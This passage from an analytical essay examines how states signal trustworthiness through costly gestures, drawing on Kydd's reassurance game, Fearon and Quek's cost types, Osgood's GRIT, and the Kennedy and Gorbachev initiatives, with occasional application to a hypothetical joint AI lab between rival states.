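Offensive realists argue that if a gesture is safe enough for a peaceful state to make, an aggressor can safely make it too. If a state cuts its army but can still fully defend itself, an aggressor could make the same cut and wait for a better opportunity. A cut so deep that no aggressor would match it may leave the state unable to resist an attack. The problem gets harder as the eventual prize, which Kydd calls the main round, becomes more valuable, because almost any gesture is small by comparison. A state that hopes to dominate a region, or to control the most powerful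 AI system, has good reason to make many concessions first if they help it get there.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that a peaceful state must make large concessions to stand out when observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and defence has the advantage. In those conditions every state has reason to buy defensive weapons, including states with bad aims, so buying them is weak evidence of peaceful intent. Many scholars had thought reassurance was easiest in those conditions, because a state could give up offensive weapons safely. Montgomery found that states could reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when observers can tell the two kinds of weapon apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. He illustrated the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's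 arms control policies.

Yoder argues that even an exploitative state would sign an arms control agreement that improved its relative position. To show good faith, a state has to sign an agreement that favours the other side, which leaves it more exposed even if it is honest.

Rosato argues more generally in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) that great powers can rarely if ever be confident of each other's good intentions, because the information they would need is so hard to get. He disputes even cases that others regard as examples of trust, such as Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time, or Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, describes competition among great powers as endemic over the past 226 years. But this record does not show that reassurance is impossible, because it would look much the same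 if many great powers had been exploitative, or if trustworthy ones had seldom tried gestures of the right size.

Kydd replies that a gesture of some intermediate size always works. Yoder and Haynes quote his conclusion that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". If Kydd's assumptions hold, he refutes the claim that every safe gesture is easy to fake. When trust is 0.1, an exploitative state that makes a gesture with a weight of 0.22 loses 0.22 and gains only 0.20, so it will not imitate. A trustworthy state comes out 0.024 ahead, so it will make the gesture. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, also answered an earlier article by Rosato on whether great powers can discern intentions.

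Those margins are about 1% of the payoff of 2 that a trustworthy state gets from cooperation in the main round. A slight misjudgement of how much either type would lose by making the gesture could reverse the result. The states also need to estimate each other's trust, and few intelligence services could do so precisely enough. Solving the two conditions for t shows that a given gesture separates the types only when trust lies between α / (2(1 + α)) and α / 2. For a weight of 0.22, that means between 9% and 11%. If trust were 15%, exploitative states would imitate the gesture, and if it were 8%, no trustworthy state would make it.

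A leader who made this gesture would also expect the partner to cheat nine times in ten. The small chance of lasting cooperation justifies the risk on average, but the leader may lose office before repeating the gesture often enough to benefit.

The realist case is much weaker at moderate levels of distrust. When trust is 1/3, the largest workable gesture is three times the smallest, and a gesture with a weight of 1 would separate the types at any level of trust from 25% to 50%. States could therefore make sizeable errors and still succeed. Yoder and Haynes note that Kydd's model implies a narrower range of workable gestures at lower trust, so states could often miss a solution even if, as he claims, one always exists. In their laboratory test, players with little initial trust reassured each other less often.

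The dispute is therefore largely about how distrustful real governments are. Kydd has shown that distrust alone does not make reassurance impossible. But the pessimists are probably right that one well-judged gesture cannot be relied on to reassure a bitter rival.

### Stakes that states cannot adjust

Kydd's result assumes that states can choose how much is at stake in the first round. They often can, for example by withdrawing two divisions instead of ten or limiting an inspection to one site. Some choices are harder to divide. In a joint AI lab, a partner that copies a model's full weights has the whole model, and the copying cannot be undone.

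If the stakes do not change, a minimum level of trust appears. Setting α = 1, so that the first round matters exactly as much as the main one, turns the trustworthy state's condition into

1 ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t), or t ≥ 1/4.

If trust is below 1/4, a trustworthy state will not cooperate in the first round. Neither will an exploitative one, since it would lose 1 by cooperating and gain less than 0.5. The only possible outcome is that both types defect in both rounds. In models that give the two rounds equal weight, very distrustful states therefore cannot begin to build trust, while Kydd finds that they always can. The two results are consistent because the minimum level of trust needed falls with the first-round stakes. It is 1/6 when α is 0.5 and 1/12 when α is 0.2, and it approaches zero as the first round becomes trivial.

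Two states with trust of 0.2 would therefore fail to reassure each other if their only opening move were as important as the main project. They could succeed with a pilot about half as important, which falls inside their window of 0.40 to 0.67. If they cannot make the gesture smaller, they might look for one whose payoff depends less on what the partner does, such as some domestic reforms.

A gesture can also be too small to show good faith. If the same two states chose a pilot with a weight of 0.1, an exploitative state would be tempted to behave well until the main project began. A negotiator who keeps cutting a proposal until everyone is comfortable with it may make it useless as a test.

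### Unequal losses and unequal trust

Kydd's result also depends on the assumption that trustworthy and exploitative states lose equally when a partner cheats them. Yoder and Haynes explain this assumption by saying that both value their security, so cooperation is equally dangerous for each.

Suppose instead that a trustworthy state loses L times as much as an exploitative one when cheated in the first round. Its condition becomes

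tα + 2t ≥ (1 − t)Lα,

while the exploitative state still declines to imitate when α is at least 2t. Some weight satisfies both conditions only if

L ≤ (1 + t) / (1 − t).

When trust is 1/3, some gesture still works as long as the trustworthy state would lose no more than twice as much as the untrustworthy one. At 0.1 the limit falls to 22% more, and at 0.01 to 2% more. Even a small difference in vulnerability can therefore invalidate the claim that some gesture works at every level of trust.

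Such a difference could easily arise if an exploitative state had prepared for betrayal by keeping larger forces in reserve. Similarly, a saboteur in a joint AI lab might run a secret rival project and so lose little if the shared model failed, while an honest member that had closed its own programme could lose a great deal. Honest members could also have better fallbacks than saboteurs, in which case L would be below 1 and the window would be wider.

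Yoder and Haynes report that Kydd's main results still hold when states trust each other unequally, but with the payoffs used here the two states may need to risk different amounts. Suppose A's trust in B is 1/3 and B's trust in A is 0.1. A's window runs from 0.67 to 2 and B's from 0.20 to 0.25, so no single weight separates the types on both sides. The more trusting state has to put more at stake because an exploitative state in its position would see a better chance of cheating a trustworthy partner later. If both states contribute to the same pilot on equal terms, a gesture large enough to test A will be too risky for B.

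Real states also differ by degrees, whereas the game has only two types. A mildly exploitative state might get 1.9 from mutual cooperation and 2 from cheating. It gives up almost nothing by cooperating with a cooperator in the first round, so it is more willing to imitate a cooperative state. If such states are rare, they stop imitating only when α reaches 2t / (1 − 0.9t). At trust of 1/3, this raises the lower limit from 0.67 to 0.95. At trust of 0.1, the limit rises only from 0.20 to 0.22, but that removes two fifths of an already narrow window. When a mildly exploitative state cheats, it harms its partner as much as a more exploitative one would. Yoder sees a similar weakness in defensive weapons. Where they are both easy to recognise and more efficient, some exploitative states will buy them too, and only the most extreme will reveal themselves by refusing.

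Finally, each state in the game sees exactly what the other did in the first round. If cheating could be hidden, a partner could cheat, keep its profit from the pilot and still appear to have cooperated. If trust starts at 0.1 and cheating goes unnoticed more than one time in nine, a clean record is not enough to raise trust to 1/2. If trust starts at 1/3, a clean record is enough as long as no more than half of all cheating goes unnoticed.

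### Making a larger gesture safer

So far, changing α has raised or lowered everything together, including the danger to an honest state and what an exploitative state gives up by behaving well. The realist argument is strongest when these two cannot be separated. Safeguards can separate them by reducing what a state loses when its partner cheats.

Suppose two states have trust of 0.1, and safeguards cut the first-round loss from being cheated to a quarter for both types. An exploitative state that imitates a trustworthy one still gives up α when its partner cooperates, but loses only 0.25α when its partner defects. Its average loss is 0.1α + 0.9 × 0.25α, or 0.325α, so it declines to imitate once α reaches about 0.62. A trustworthy state cooperates when 0.1α + 0.2 ≥ 0.225α, which holds for α up to 1.6. Only the trustworthy state therefore cooperates when α is between about 0.62 and 1.6, compared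 with 0.20 to 0.25 without the safeguards.

The gesture has to be larger than before, but the states no longer need to judge its size so exactly. If the first round had to be as important as the main one, the minimum trust required would drop from 1/4 to 1/13. The safeguards may also reduce what a cheat can gain, which makes good behaviour easier to fake, but they would still help even if that gain fell considerably. If an exploitative state's extra profit from cheating in the first round also fell to a quarter, the window would still run from 0.8 to 1.6.

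This is similar to Montgomery's one favourable case, in which a state can also show its motives without endangering itself. For a joint AI lab, the calculation favours a substantial pilot with strong protection over a trivial one with none. For example, members might share a valuable model but keep their own backups so they could recover from tampering. Protecting the pilot by leaving out everything worth tampering with would be a mistake, because an exploitative member could then behave well while giving up almost nothing.

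## Choosing what kind of cost to bear

Once a state has decided how much to risk, it still has to choose what kind of cost to bear. It might spend money now, stake its leaders' reputation on a promise, or give up weapons. Some of these costs distinguish benign states from hostile ones much better than others do.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) divides costly signals into two kinds. A state sinks costs when it incurs them now, whatever it does later, as when it spends money mobilising troops. A state ties its hands when it creates a cost that it will bear later only if it breaks its word, usually an audience cost, which is the political damage leaders suffer at home for going back on a public commitment. Scholars have mostly used the distinction to explain how states make threats believable, but it also applies to promises of good behaviour.

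Suppose a state knows its partner is trustworthy, but the partner does not yet trust it. Under the payoffs used so far, winning the partner's trust is worth 2 to either type of state. A trustworthy state moves from mutual defection (0) to mutual cooperation (2), and an exploitative state moves from 0 to the 2 it gets by cheating a cooperator. If burning money could win that trust, both types would be willing to burn up to 2 but no more, so the partner would learn nothing about the state's type from any amount burned. To separate the types, a gesture has to cost a trustworthy state less than 2 and an exploitative state more than 2.

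Plain expense can still work as a signal if the two types of state expect different returns from being trusted. In a partnership of five equally important rounds, a trustworthy state expects a total payoff of 10. An exploitative state does best by cooperating four times and cheating in the last round, for a total of 6. An entry fee between 6 and 10 would therefore attract the trustworthy state and deter the exploitative one. But if the last round mattered a hundred times as much as each of the others, as the finished system might in a joint AI lab, the fee would have to fall between 204 and 208, a range too narrow for anyone to hit reliably.

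A state can instead tie its hands by publicly promising to cooperate, so that it would incur a penalty for cheating. A trustworthy state never incurs the penalty because it has no wish to cheat. An exploitative state gets 2 minus the penalty if it cheats and 1 if it keeps its word, so it cheats when the penalty is below 1 and cooperates when the penalty is above 1. It makes the promise in both cases, because it would get 0 without its partner's trust. A large enough penalty therefore protects the partner, but the partner still cannot tell which type of state it faces. An exploitative state would refuse to promise only if keeping the promise were worse than having no deal, for example because the promise ruled out a conquest it valued more.

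Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, two effects that earlier scholars had often confused. Commitment is enough for a partner that cares only about how the other state behaves while the penalty applies, but a partner that expects the penalty to lapse or stop deterring still needs to know the other state's type.

### Costs paid later and costs recovered

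In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that sunk costs and tied hands differ in when the state bears the cost and whether its later conduct affects the amount. Combining these two differences gives four kinds of cost. The two additional kinds are installment costs, which a state bears in the future whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it bears now but can partly or fully recover through later conduct.

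| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of later conduct | Peaceful example | State it deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Building a testing centre for partners to use | One that expects much less from a lasting partnership than an honest state does |
| Tied hands | Later | Only a state that breaks its word pays | Publicly promising to keep troops away from a border | One that plans to break the promise and would suffer for it |
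| Installment | Later | None | Binding itself to host foreign inspectors for ten years | One that would have to hide something at every visit |
| Reducible | Now | Good conduct recovers the cost | Converting arms factories to make goods for the partner's market | One that plans to turn on the partner before the factories pay for themselves |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the scheme to AI. Its examples of installment costs include tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres. It classes investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, as a reducible cost.

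Installment costs can be substantial. Quek estimates that maintaining one NATO nuclear base costs roughly $260 million a year, while the special facilities that hold the weapons at existing airbases cost $384 million in total. But a state may be able to stop paying. If a state promises ten yearly payments of 0.3, it pays 3 in all if it is honest, but only 0.6 if it plans to cheat and stop paying after two years. The gesture then costs the honest state more, the reverse of what reassurance requires. Quek notes that a state may need to tie its hands to make such payments believable. Inspections avoid part of the problem because a state with something to hide bears an extra cost from the first visit.

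Reducible costs have an advantage over tied hands because the state has already paid, so nobody has to be willing to punish it later. For example, a member of a joint AI lab could put down a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. But an honest state may lose its money through no fault of its own, as when the partner closes its market and the converted factories stand idle.

Quek developed the idea mainly for threats. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. This did little to help the United States win a war, but it made fighting one less costly, so his threats became more believable. Quek mentions the inverse, an act that makes a threat more costly to carry out, but does not pursue it. The inverse is more useful for reassurance, because a government that leaves its cities without bomb shelters, or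 comes to depend on its neighbour's gas, makes its own aggression more costly.

To see how people judge the four kinds of cost, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant learned that the threat carried one of these costs, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

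| Kind of cost | Rating at no cost | Rating at low cost | Rating at high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four kinds of cost, only reducible costs made a threat more believable at a low level than at zero. The results suggest that low-cost signals are often wasted, but they are weaker evidence that reducible costs are best. At zero cost, all four descriptions amounted to the same costless threat, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the increase from no cost to high cost for every kind except reducible. Reducible costs also started with the lowest rating and ended almost level with tied hands. Every participant judged a threat, so the experiment does not show how people would judge a promise of restraint.

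### Arms, treaties and institutions

Real gestures usually combine several kinds of cost. When a state reduces its army, it ties its own hands by making an attack harder, and it also bears a sunk cost because it is less able to defend itself against anyone. Suppose a reduction would cost any state 1 in protection against a third country, and would cost an exploitative state another 1.5 in conquests it could no longer attempt. Being trusted is again worth 2. A trustworthy state makes the reduction because it loses only 1, while an exploitative state refuses because it would lose 2.5. If the third country becomes more dangerous and the shared cost rises above 2, neither makes the reduction. If the shared cost falls below 0.5, both do. The same reduction can therefore be convincing from a state with one moderately threatening neighbour, too dangerous for a state surrounded by enemies, and uninformative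 from a state with nobody else to fear.

An honest state seems to lose less by passing up an easy conquest, but Yoder points out that this restraint can still hurt it. An island that controls a strait is useful to a state that only wants to protect its shipping, and if the state leaves the island alone, a hostile power may take it. Restraint reveals the most about a state's intentions when the territory would satisfy an ambition but add little to security. The conquest must also be easy, because even an exploitative state would leave a well-defended island alone.

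An honest state faces a similar trade-off when it chooses weapons. Where attack is cheaper than defence, a state that buys only defensive weapons pays more for the same protection. An exploitative state that did this would pay the same premium and also give up its chance of conquest, so the choice is good evidence of peaceful aims. Where defence is cheaper, an honest state pays no premium, but some exploitative states will also buy defensive weapons, as the previous section explained. In both cases observers must be able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and Yoder notes that they often cannot for the leading weapons of their time.

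An arms control treaty must favour the other side to show good faith, and verification puts an honest state at further risk, because inspectors who can confirm that it is complying may also learn where it is vulnerable. Yoder cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that uses this problem to explain why arms control is rare. Reassuring a partner through economic ties also makes a state vulnerable. If two states depend on each other equally, an exploitative state may welcome the trade as much as an honest one would. To reassure its partner, a state therefore has to depend on the partner more than the partner depends on it, which gives the partner a means of coercion.

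Joining an international institution is weak evidence of benign intent, since a state that wants to rewrite the rules also has reason to join. Building or funding one is stronger evidence, but an honest state may decline because someone else will pay. In the late nineteenth century, Britain upheld an open trading system, and the United States benefited from it while keeping its own tariffs high. British leaders could not easily tell whether the Americans opposed open trade or were enjoying it at Britain's expense. American officials have had the same difficulty interpreting China's reluctance to contribute to global public goods. Similarly, a member of a joint AI lab that pays less than its share might only be saving money. Contributions would be better evidence of a member's aims if each member knew that the project would fail without its share.

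### Why an honest threat is cheaper

Yoder judges reassurance to be harder than showing resolve, partly because these gestures are costly even for an honest state. A leader who publicly vows to defend an ally would look weak or incompetent after backing down. A leader who means to fight doesn't expect to back down, and so expects no penalty for making the vow. Such a leader can make the strongest vow available, so by Fearon's reasoning a cautious vow suggests doubt. A bluffer must either make the strongest vow and risk the full penalty, or make a weaker one and reveal the bluff.

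Even the sunk costs of a threat bring some benefit to a state that intends to carry it out. Sending troops and weapons to the scene of a dispute costs money, but it improves the state's chances if it has to fight. A bluffer who plans to withdraw pays for the deployment and gets no use from it.

Yoder considers whether peaceful states could tie their hands at equally low cost. Kydd had suggested that leaders might publicly embrace a pacifist ideology, so that their own supporters would turn against them if they attacked anyone. But those supporters would also object to firmness against a hostile third country. Allies could punish a broken promise by leaving, but only if the state needs them, they have somewhere else to go, and they dislike the breach. Allies that share the state's rival may not dislike it. Reassurance also usually has to hold for decades, whereas a crisis may end within weeks,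 under the leader who made the threat. Yoder quotes Fearon's observation that promises about the distant future bind poorly because leaders and circumstances change.

The contrast between reassurance and threats is probably less sharp in practice. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. If governments rarely use this free method of proving resolve, its availability matters less. A sincere threat is also not entirely free, because a leader who has made it impossible to back down may have to fight a war that a vaguer statement would have avoided. Fearon's model implies that tying hands carries a greater risk of war than sinking costs.

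Yoder also compares the signals that scholars have written about, and acknowledges that how often states use each kind is an empirical question. Some gestures of good faith may be easy for honest states to make but little studied. One example would be inspections that let a partner check for tampering without exposing the host's other secrets, if engineers could devise a way to do them. The argument is strongest for disarmament and other gestures that work by making the sender vulnerable.

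### Whether publics punish broken assurances

Hand-tying would let honest states reassure others with little sacrifice if voters punished leaders for breaking promises of restraint. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 2,226 Americans recruited online in the summer of 2014. Participants read that one country had invaded another. Some read that the US president had promised to stay out, and others that he had threatened to send troops if the attack continued. Participants then learned whether he had sent troops and said whether they approved of how he handled the situation.

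| What the president said and did | Approval | Approval if he cited new information |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| Threatened to intervene but stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened to intervene and did so | 53% | Not tested |
| Promised to stay out but intervened | 41% | 51% |

Comparing presidents who ended up doing the same thing isolates the penalty for inconsistency. The president lost 22 points for breaking the threat and 12 for breaking the promise. Levy and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken the promise to mean staying out only for the time being, in which case intervening later did not clearly break it.

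The last column is more damaging to the idea of tied hands. It shows approval when the president said that new information had changed the national interest and that military experts agreed. After a broken promise, this explanation cut the penalty from 12 points to 2, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An exploitative leader could offer the same excuse, and the public could seldom check it. After a broken threat, a president who gave this explanation had approval 14 points higher than one who had never made the threat.

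Takei and Paolino (2022), in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. They again found that the public punished a president for abandoning a threat, but found no penalty for breaking a promise to stay out. They suggest that the earlier result may hold only in some periods or contexts. The original estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 19 points, so the true penalty could be small without being zero. Neither result gives a suspicious government much reason to rely on the other side's voters to punish a broken promise.

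Both experiments also tested an easier case than reassurance between rivals. The president promised to stay out of someone else's war, and he made that promise at least as much to Americans as to the invader. Fewer people at home may defend a promise to an adversary. Yoder observes that publics are often hawkish and are more willing to punish concessions than shows of strength. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain by it. As calculated earlier, a penalty restrains an exploitative state only if it exceeds the gain from cheating, and voters who share in that gain are unlikely to impose such a large penalty.

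A state's past conduct can support its assurances even if voters would not enforce them. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imagined crisis. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus, and said it looked forward to peaceful relations afterwards. Some participants read that China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam, while others read that it had later pressed for more. The researchers also varied whether China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region.

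A record of keeping the bargain raised participants' belief in China's assurance by about a third of a point on a five-point scale and made them about 13% less willing to resist China's demand. It had no detectable effect on how seriously they took China's threat. Military superiority made the threat more believable but lowered belief in the assurance by about a fifth of a point. The effects are modest, and because China's assurance came with a demand, the experiment did not test a state seeking trust for its own sake. The results do suggest that a strong state needs a good record more than a weak one does, and that it can build one only by keeping bargains when it could have pressed for more.

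## Making the first move and following it up

A state with no record of keeping bargains with a rival has to start one, usually before the rival has done anything to earn it. The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out a plan for doing this in a 1962 book and restated it in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983). He called the plan graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

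### Osgood's plan

Under GRIT, a government declares that it intends to reduce tension, then announces one small step and its date. It invites the rival to respond in some form, but takes the step on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If not, the government keeps taking steps about as risky as the first. Osgood compared this persistence to pounding on a nail, because each small act adds to the pressure to respond.

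Osgood's first two rules limit the danger. No step may leave the state unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack or to meet a conventional attack with conventional forces. The state should also spread its steps over different activities and regions. This keeps it from badly weakening itself in any one of them and gives the rival more ways to respond. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a news report of a talk he gave, mentions that the United States could withdraw from some foreign bases, or could make its early warning system work in both directions to show that it did not intend to strike first.

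Other rules concern how the rival will interpret the steps. The invitation should not specify the reply, because that would sound like a demand backed by a threat. Osgood believed that voluntarily deciding to reciprocate softens a rival more than anything else. He also ruled out mixing conciliatory steps with threats, since each makes the other less believable, and wanted early steps to be easy for the rival to verify. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his description of GRIT as "more like courtship than marriage, more like a conversation than a prayer".

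### Tit-for-tat and rising stakes

The best-known alternative to GRIT is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying whatever the partner did last. It won a tournament in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had more than sixty computer programs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. If two states are already competing, tit-for-tat keeps them competing, because each copies the other's last hostile move. GRIT can break this cycle because one side cooperates without waiting for the other. But a rival could accept every concession and give nothing back, so Osgood kept unanswered steps small.

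A rival that responds now and plans to cheat later is a harder problem. In Kydd's two-round game, a gesture exposes exploitative states only if it is large enough compared with what comes after it, whereas GRIT starts small and grows. Suppose that a step has stakes of s, that the next has stakes of s′, and that the next will take place with probability q if the state behaves well now. With the payoffs used so far, an exploitative state gets 2s by cheating now and nothing afterwards. If it waits, it gets s now and 2s′ from cheating at the next step, should there be one. It therefore keeps behaving well when

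s + 2qs′ > 2s, or qs′ > s/2.

If each step is twice as large as the last, an exploitative state will keep reciprocating as long as it thinks the next step is more than 25% likely. A steadily rising series therefore gives a state that plans to cheat a reason to cooperate until the largest step arrives. Bidgood, an arms control specialist who recommended GRIT for American and Russian negotiators in 2020, notes that Wheeler has raised this objection. GRIT does not itself ensure that states which reciprocate on small matters will remain trustworthy as the stakes and the temptation to cheat grow.

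Repeated reciprocation may therefore be weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it looks. Suppose A thinks the probability that B is trustworthy is 0.1, and that 80% of trustworthy states and 40% of exploitative ones would reciprocate a small step. If B reciprocates once, that probability rises to 0.18. If each later step were an independent test with the same percentages, four reciprocated steps would raise it to 0.64. But if the states that reciprocate the first step will reciprocate every step of that size, the probability stays at 0.18 however many times B reciprocates. To learn more, A needs to take a step large enough that an exploitative B would rather exploit it immediately than wait for the gains it expects to follow.

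According to Clinton St. Quarterly, one of Osgood's 1962 rules was that the rival should be unable to predict the time, place or subject of a step before its announcement. This might make it harder for a cheat to hold out for a particular prize. Small steps also have benefits that this calculation leaves out. Both sides gain from cooperation while it lasts, and a frightened but trustworthy rival learns that its partner expects to cooperate.

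### Laboratory tests of GRIT

Psychologists have tested GRIT mainly in prisoner's dilemma games against a simulated opponent. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals each play 30 rounds against one of four programmed strategies. Their GRIT opponent stated its general intention, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when a player exploited it. Under Osgood's plan, a government would also keep the means to answer an attack, but it would continue its conciliatory steps if a rival merely failed to reciprocate.

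Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors. Each then played an opponent who cooperated half the time for ten rounds, followed GRIT, tit-for-tat or complete cooperation for the next ten, and always cooperated in the last ten. In the middle rounds, both kinds of player responded cooperatively only to GRIT. The failure of complete cooperation to produce this response suggests that players need some explanation of why an opponent has become generous.

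The wording of the explanation also matters. In a similar game with 48 players, the opponent sent some of them a handwritten note after the tenth round. In one version, the opponent promised to cooperate if the player did. In the other, the opponent promised to cooperate unconditionally, as the way for both to earn the most points. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one had a larger effect.

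*Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) is the most direct comparison of GRIT with tit-for-tat. In it, 80 people played a six-choice game, described to them as an arms race, against an opponent that used GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without messages. GRIT produced more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT with messages produced the most. But players also took advantage of the GRIT opponent more often, which is the strategy's main weakness. Messages made them less likely to deceive it, though Betz concluded that the strategy might still need changes. A later experiment with 120 players tested an obvious change, adding tit-for-tat to GRIT, and found no advantage over ordinary GRIT.

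If a state retaliates, it should probably match the harm it suffered. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976), 60 women could impose ten-point penalties on an opponent, which could retaliate by taking up to 20 points. The opponent then began making honest promises to cooperate. Women who had lost ten points in retaliation cooperated more in the first rounds of promises than those who had lost five or 20.

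Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between states. He concluded that a state generally does well to reciprocate, and to use unilateral initiatives to escape when both sides have become locked in competition. This is a narrower role for GRIT than Osgood proposed, and it fits the results better, because a state that returns to reciprocity after the opening initiatives is harder to exploit.

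These experiments show that GRIT can induce cooperation, but they provide little evidence about whether the cooperation is sincere. The players risked only points, and the games had no final prize, many times larger than the rest, that would reward a player for cooperating until the end and then cheating.

### Kennedy's initiatives in 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced at American University in Washington that the United States was stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere and would not resume them unless another country tested. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that he also announced talks in Moscow on a comprehensive test ban. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the initiative and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers.

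Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed on a hotline. On 25 July they and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, and their foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. Over the following months, according to Russia Matters, each side announced cuts in fissile material production and military spending, and modest troop withdrawals from the front lines in Central Europe.

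Osgood regarded these months as the only time governments had really tried his strategy, and judged the replies roughly proportional to the initiatives. Kennedy was probably not following GRIT. Bidgood found Osgood's 1962 book listed in a guide to Kennedy's papers, but Clinton St. Quarterly reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, did not hear of GRIT until many years later. Bundy also said that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

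The gestures also required fairly little sacrifice. The United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn, and the Soviet Union was by then relying more on missiles than on bombers. The treaty let both continue testing underground. An exploitative state could have done all this, so the exchange probably revealed little about either side's long-term aims. It may have worked mainly by showing each government, after the alarm of the Cuban crisis, that the other was also ready for restraint.

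The exchange had stalled by the autumn. In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave several reasons. The administration thought Western hopes were rising too fast, West Germany objected to further accommodation, and an election year was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun taking initiatives, and Washington had to answer them or spoil the new mood. A government that starts such an exchange therefore needs to decide in advance how far it will go if the rival responds eagerly.

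### The Soviet gestures of 1985 to 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. Over the next four years his government made three gestures, each larger than the last, though the first brought no matching reply.

| Date | Soviet step | American reply |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 1985 | Stops nuclear tests until the end of the year, then repeatedly extends the moratorium | Keeps testing, and the Soviet Union resumes its own tests on 26 February 1987 |
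| 8 December 1987 | Signs the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which it destroys 1,846 missiles | Signs too, and destroys 846 missiles |
| 7 December 1988 | Announces at the United Nations a cut of 500,000 troops, about a tenth of its forces | Makes no matching unilateral cut, but in May 1989 proposes a limit of 275,000 American and 275,000 Soviet troops in Europe |

The moratorium was the closest of the three to Osgood's plan. Moscow announced it a week in advance, began on schedule, invited the United States to join and continued for almost 19 months even though the United States did not. In 1986 it also let American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan, which made the pause easier to verify. But a state that can resume testing whenever it likes gives up little by pausing, and American officials argued that the Soviet Union had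 just completed a round of tests.

The INF Treaty was negotiated, not unilateral, but its terms strongly favoured the United States. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and accepted inspections on its own territory. The treaty was therefore much better evidence of Soviet good faith than the moratorium. Kydd calls it the first important costly signal of Soviet good intentions.

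The cuts announced at the United Nations needed no American agreement. They included the withdrawal of 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. An army planning to attack Western Europe would have needed those forces most.

### Weakness or good faith

Economic weakness could also explain why the Soviet Union made concessions. In *Power, interests and trust*, Forsberg (1999) describes two common accounts of Gorbachev's choices. In one, the Soviet economy could not support another arms race, so he had to seek an accommodation. In the other, he and his advisers came to see Soviet interests differently, an outlook they called "new thinking".

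If weakness was the reason for the cuts, they were weaker evidence of good faith. In the previous section's example, any state that reduced its arms lost 1 in protection, and an exploitative state lost another 1.5 in conquests it gave up. Being trusted was worth 2, so only the trustworthy state made the reduction. If the reduction also saves money worth 1 to a state in economic trouble, the net loss falls to 0 for a trustworthy state and 1.5 for an exploitative one, so both will reduce their arms. An ambitious but nearly bankrupt state might disarm for a few years to recover.

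Weakness explains why Moscow cut its forces better than it explains which forces it cut. Moscow could have saved money by disbanding units deep inside the Soviet Union and keeping its tank divisions in Germany. Forsberg makes a similar argument about Gorbachev's slightly later decision to accept German unification but keep the Kurile Islands, which Japan claims. Germany was no more powerful than Japan, and the Soviet Union had more at stake in Germany. Forsberg attributes the difference to trust, which had grown between Soviet and German leaders but not between Soviet and Japanese ones. However, the two disputes also differed in how hard it was to preserve the existing arrangement. East Germany was collapsing, whereas Gorbachev could keep the islands by doing nothing.

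### Domestic reforms as signals

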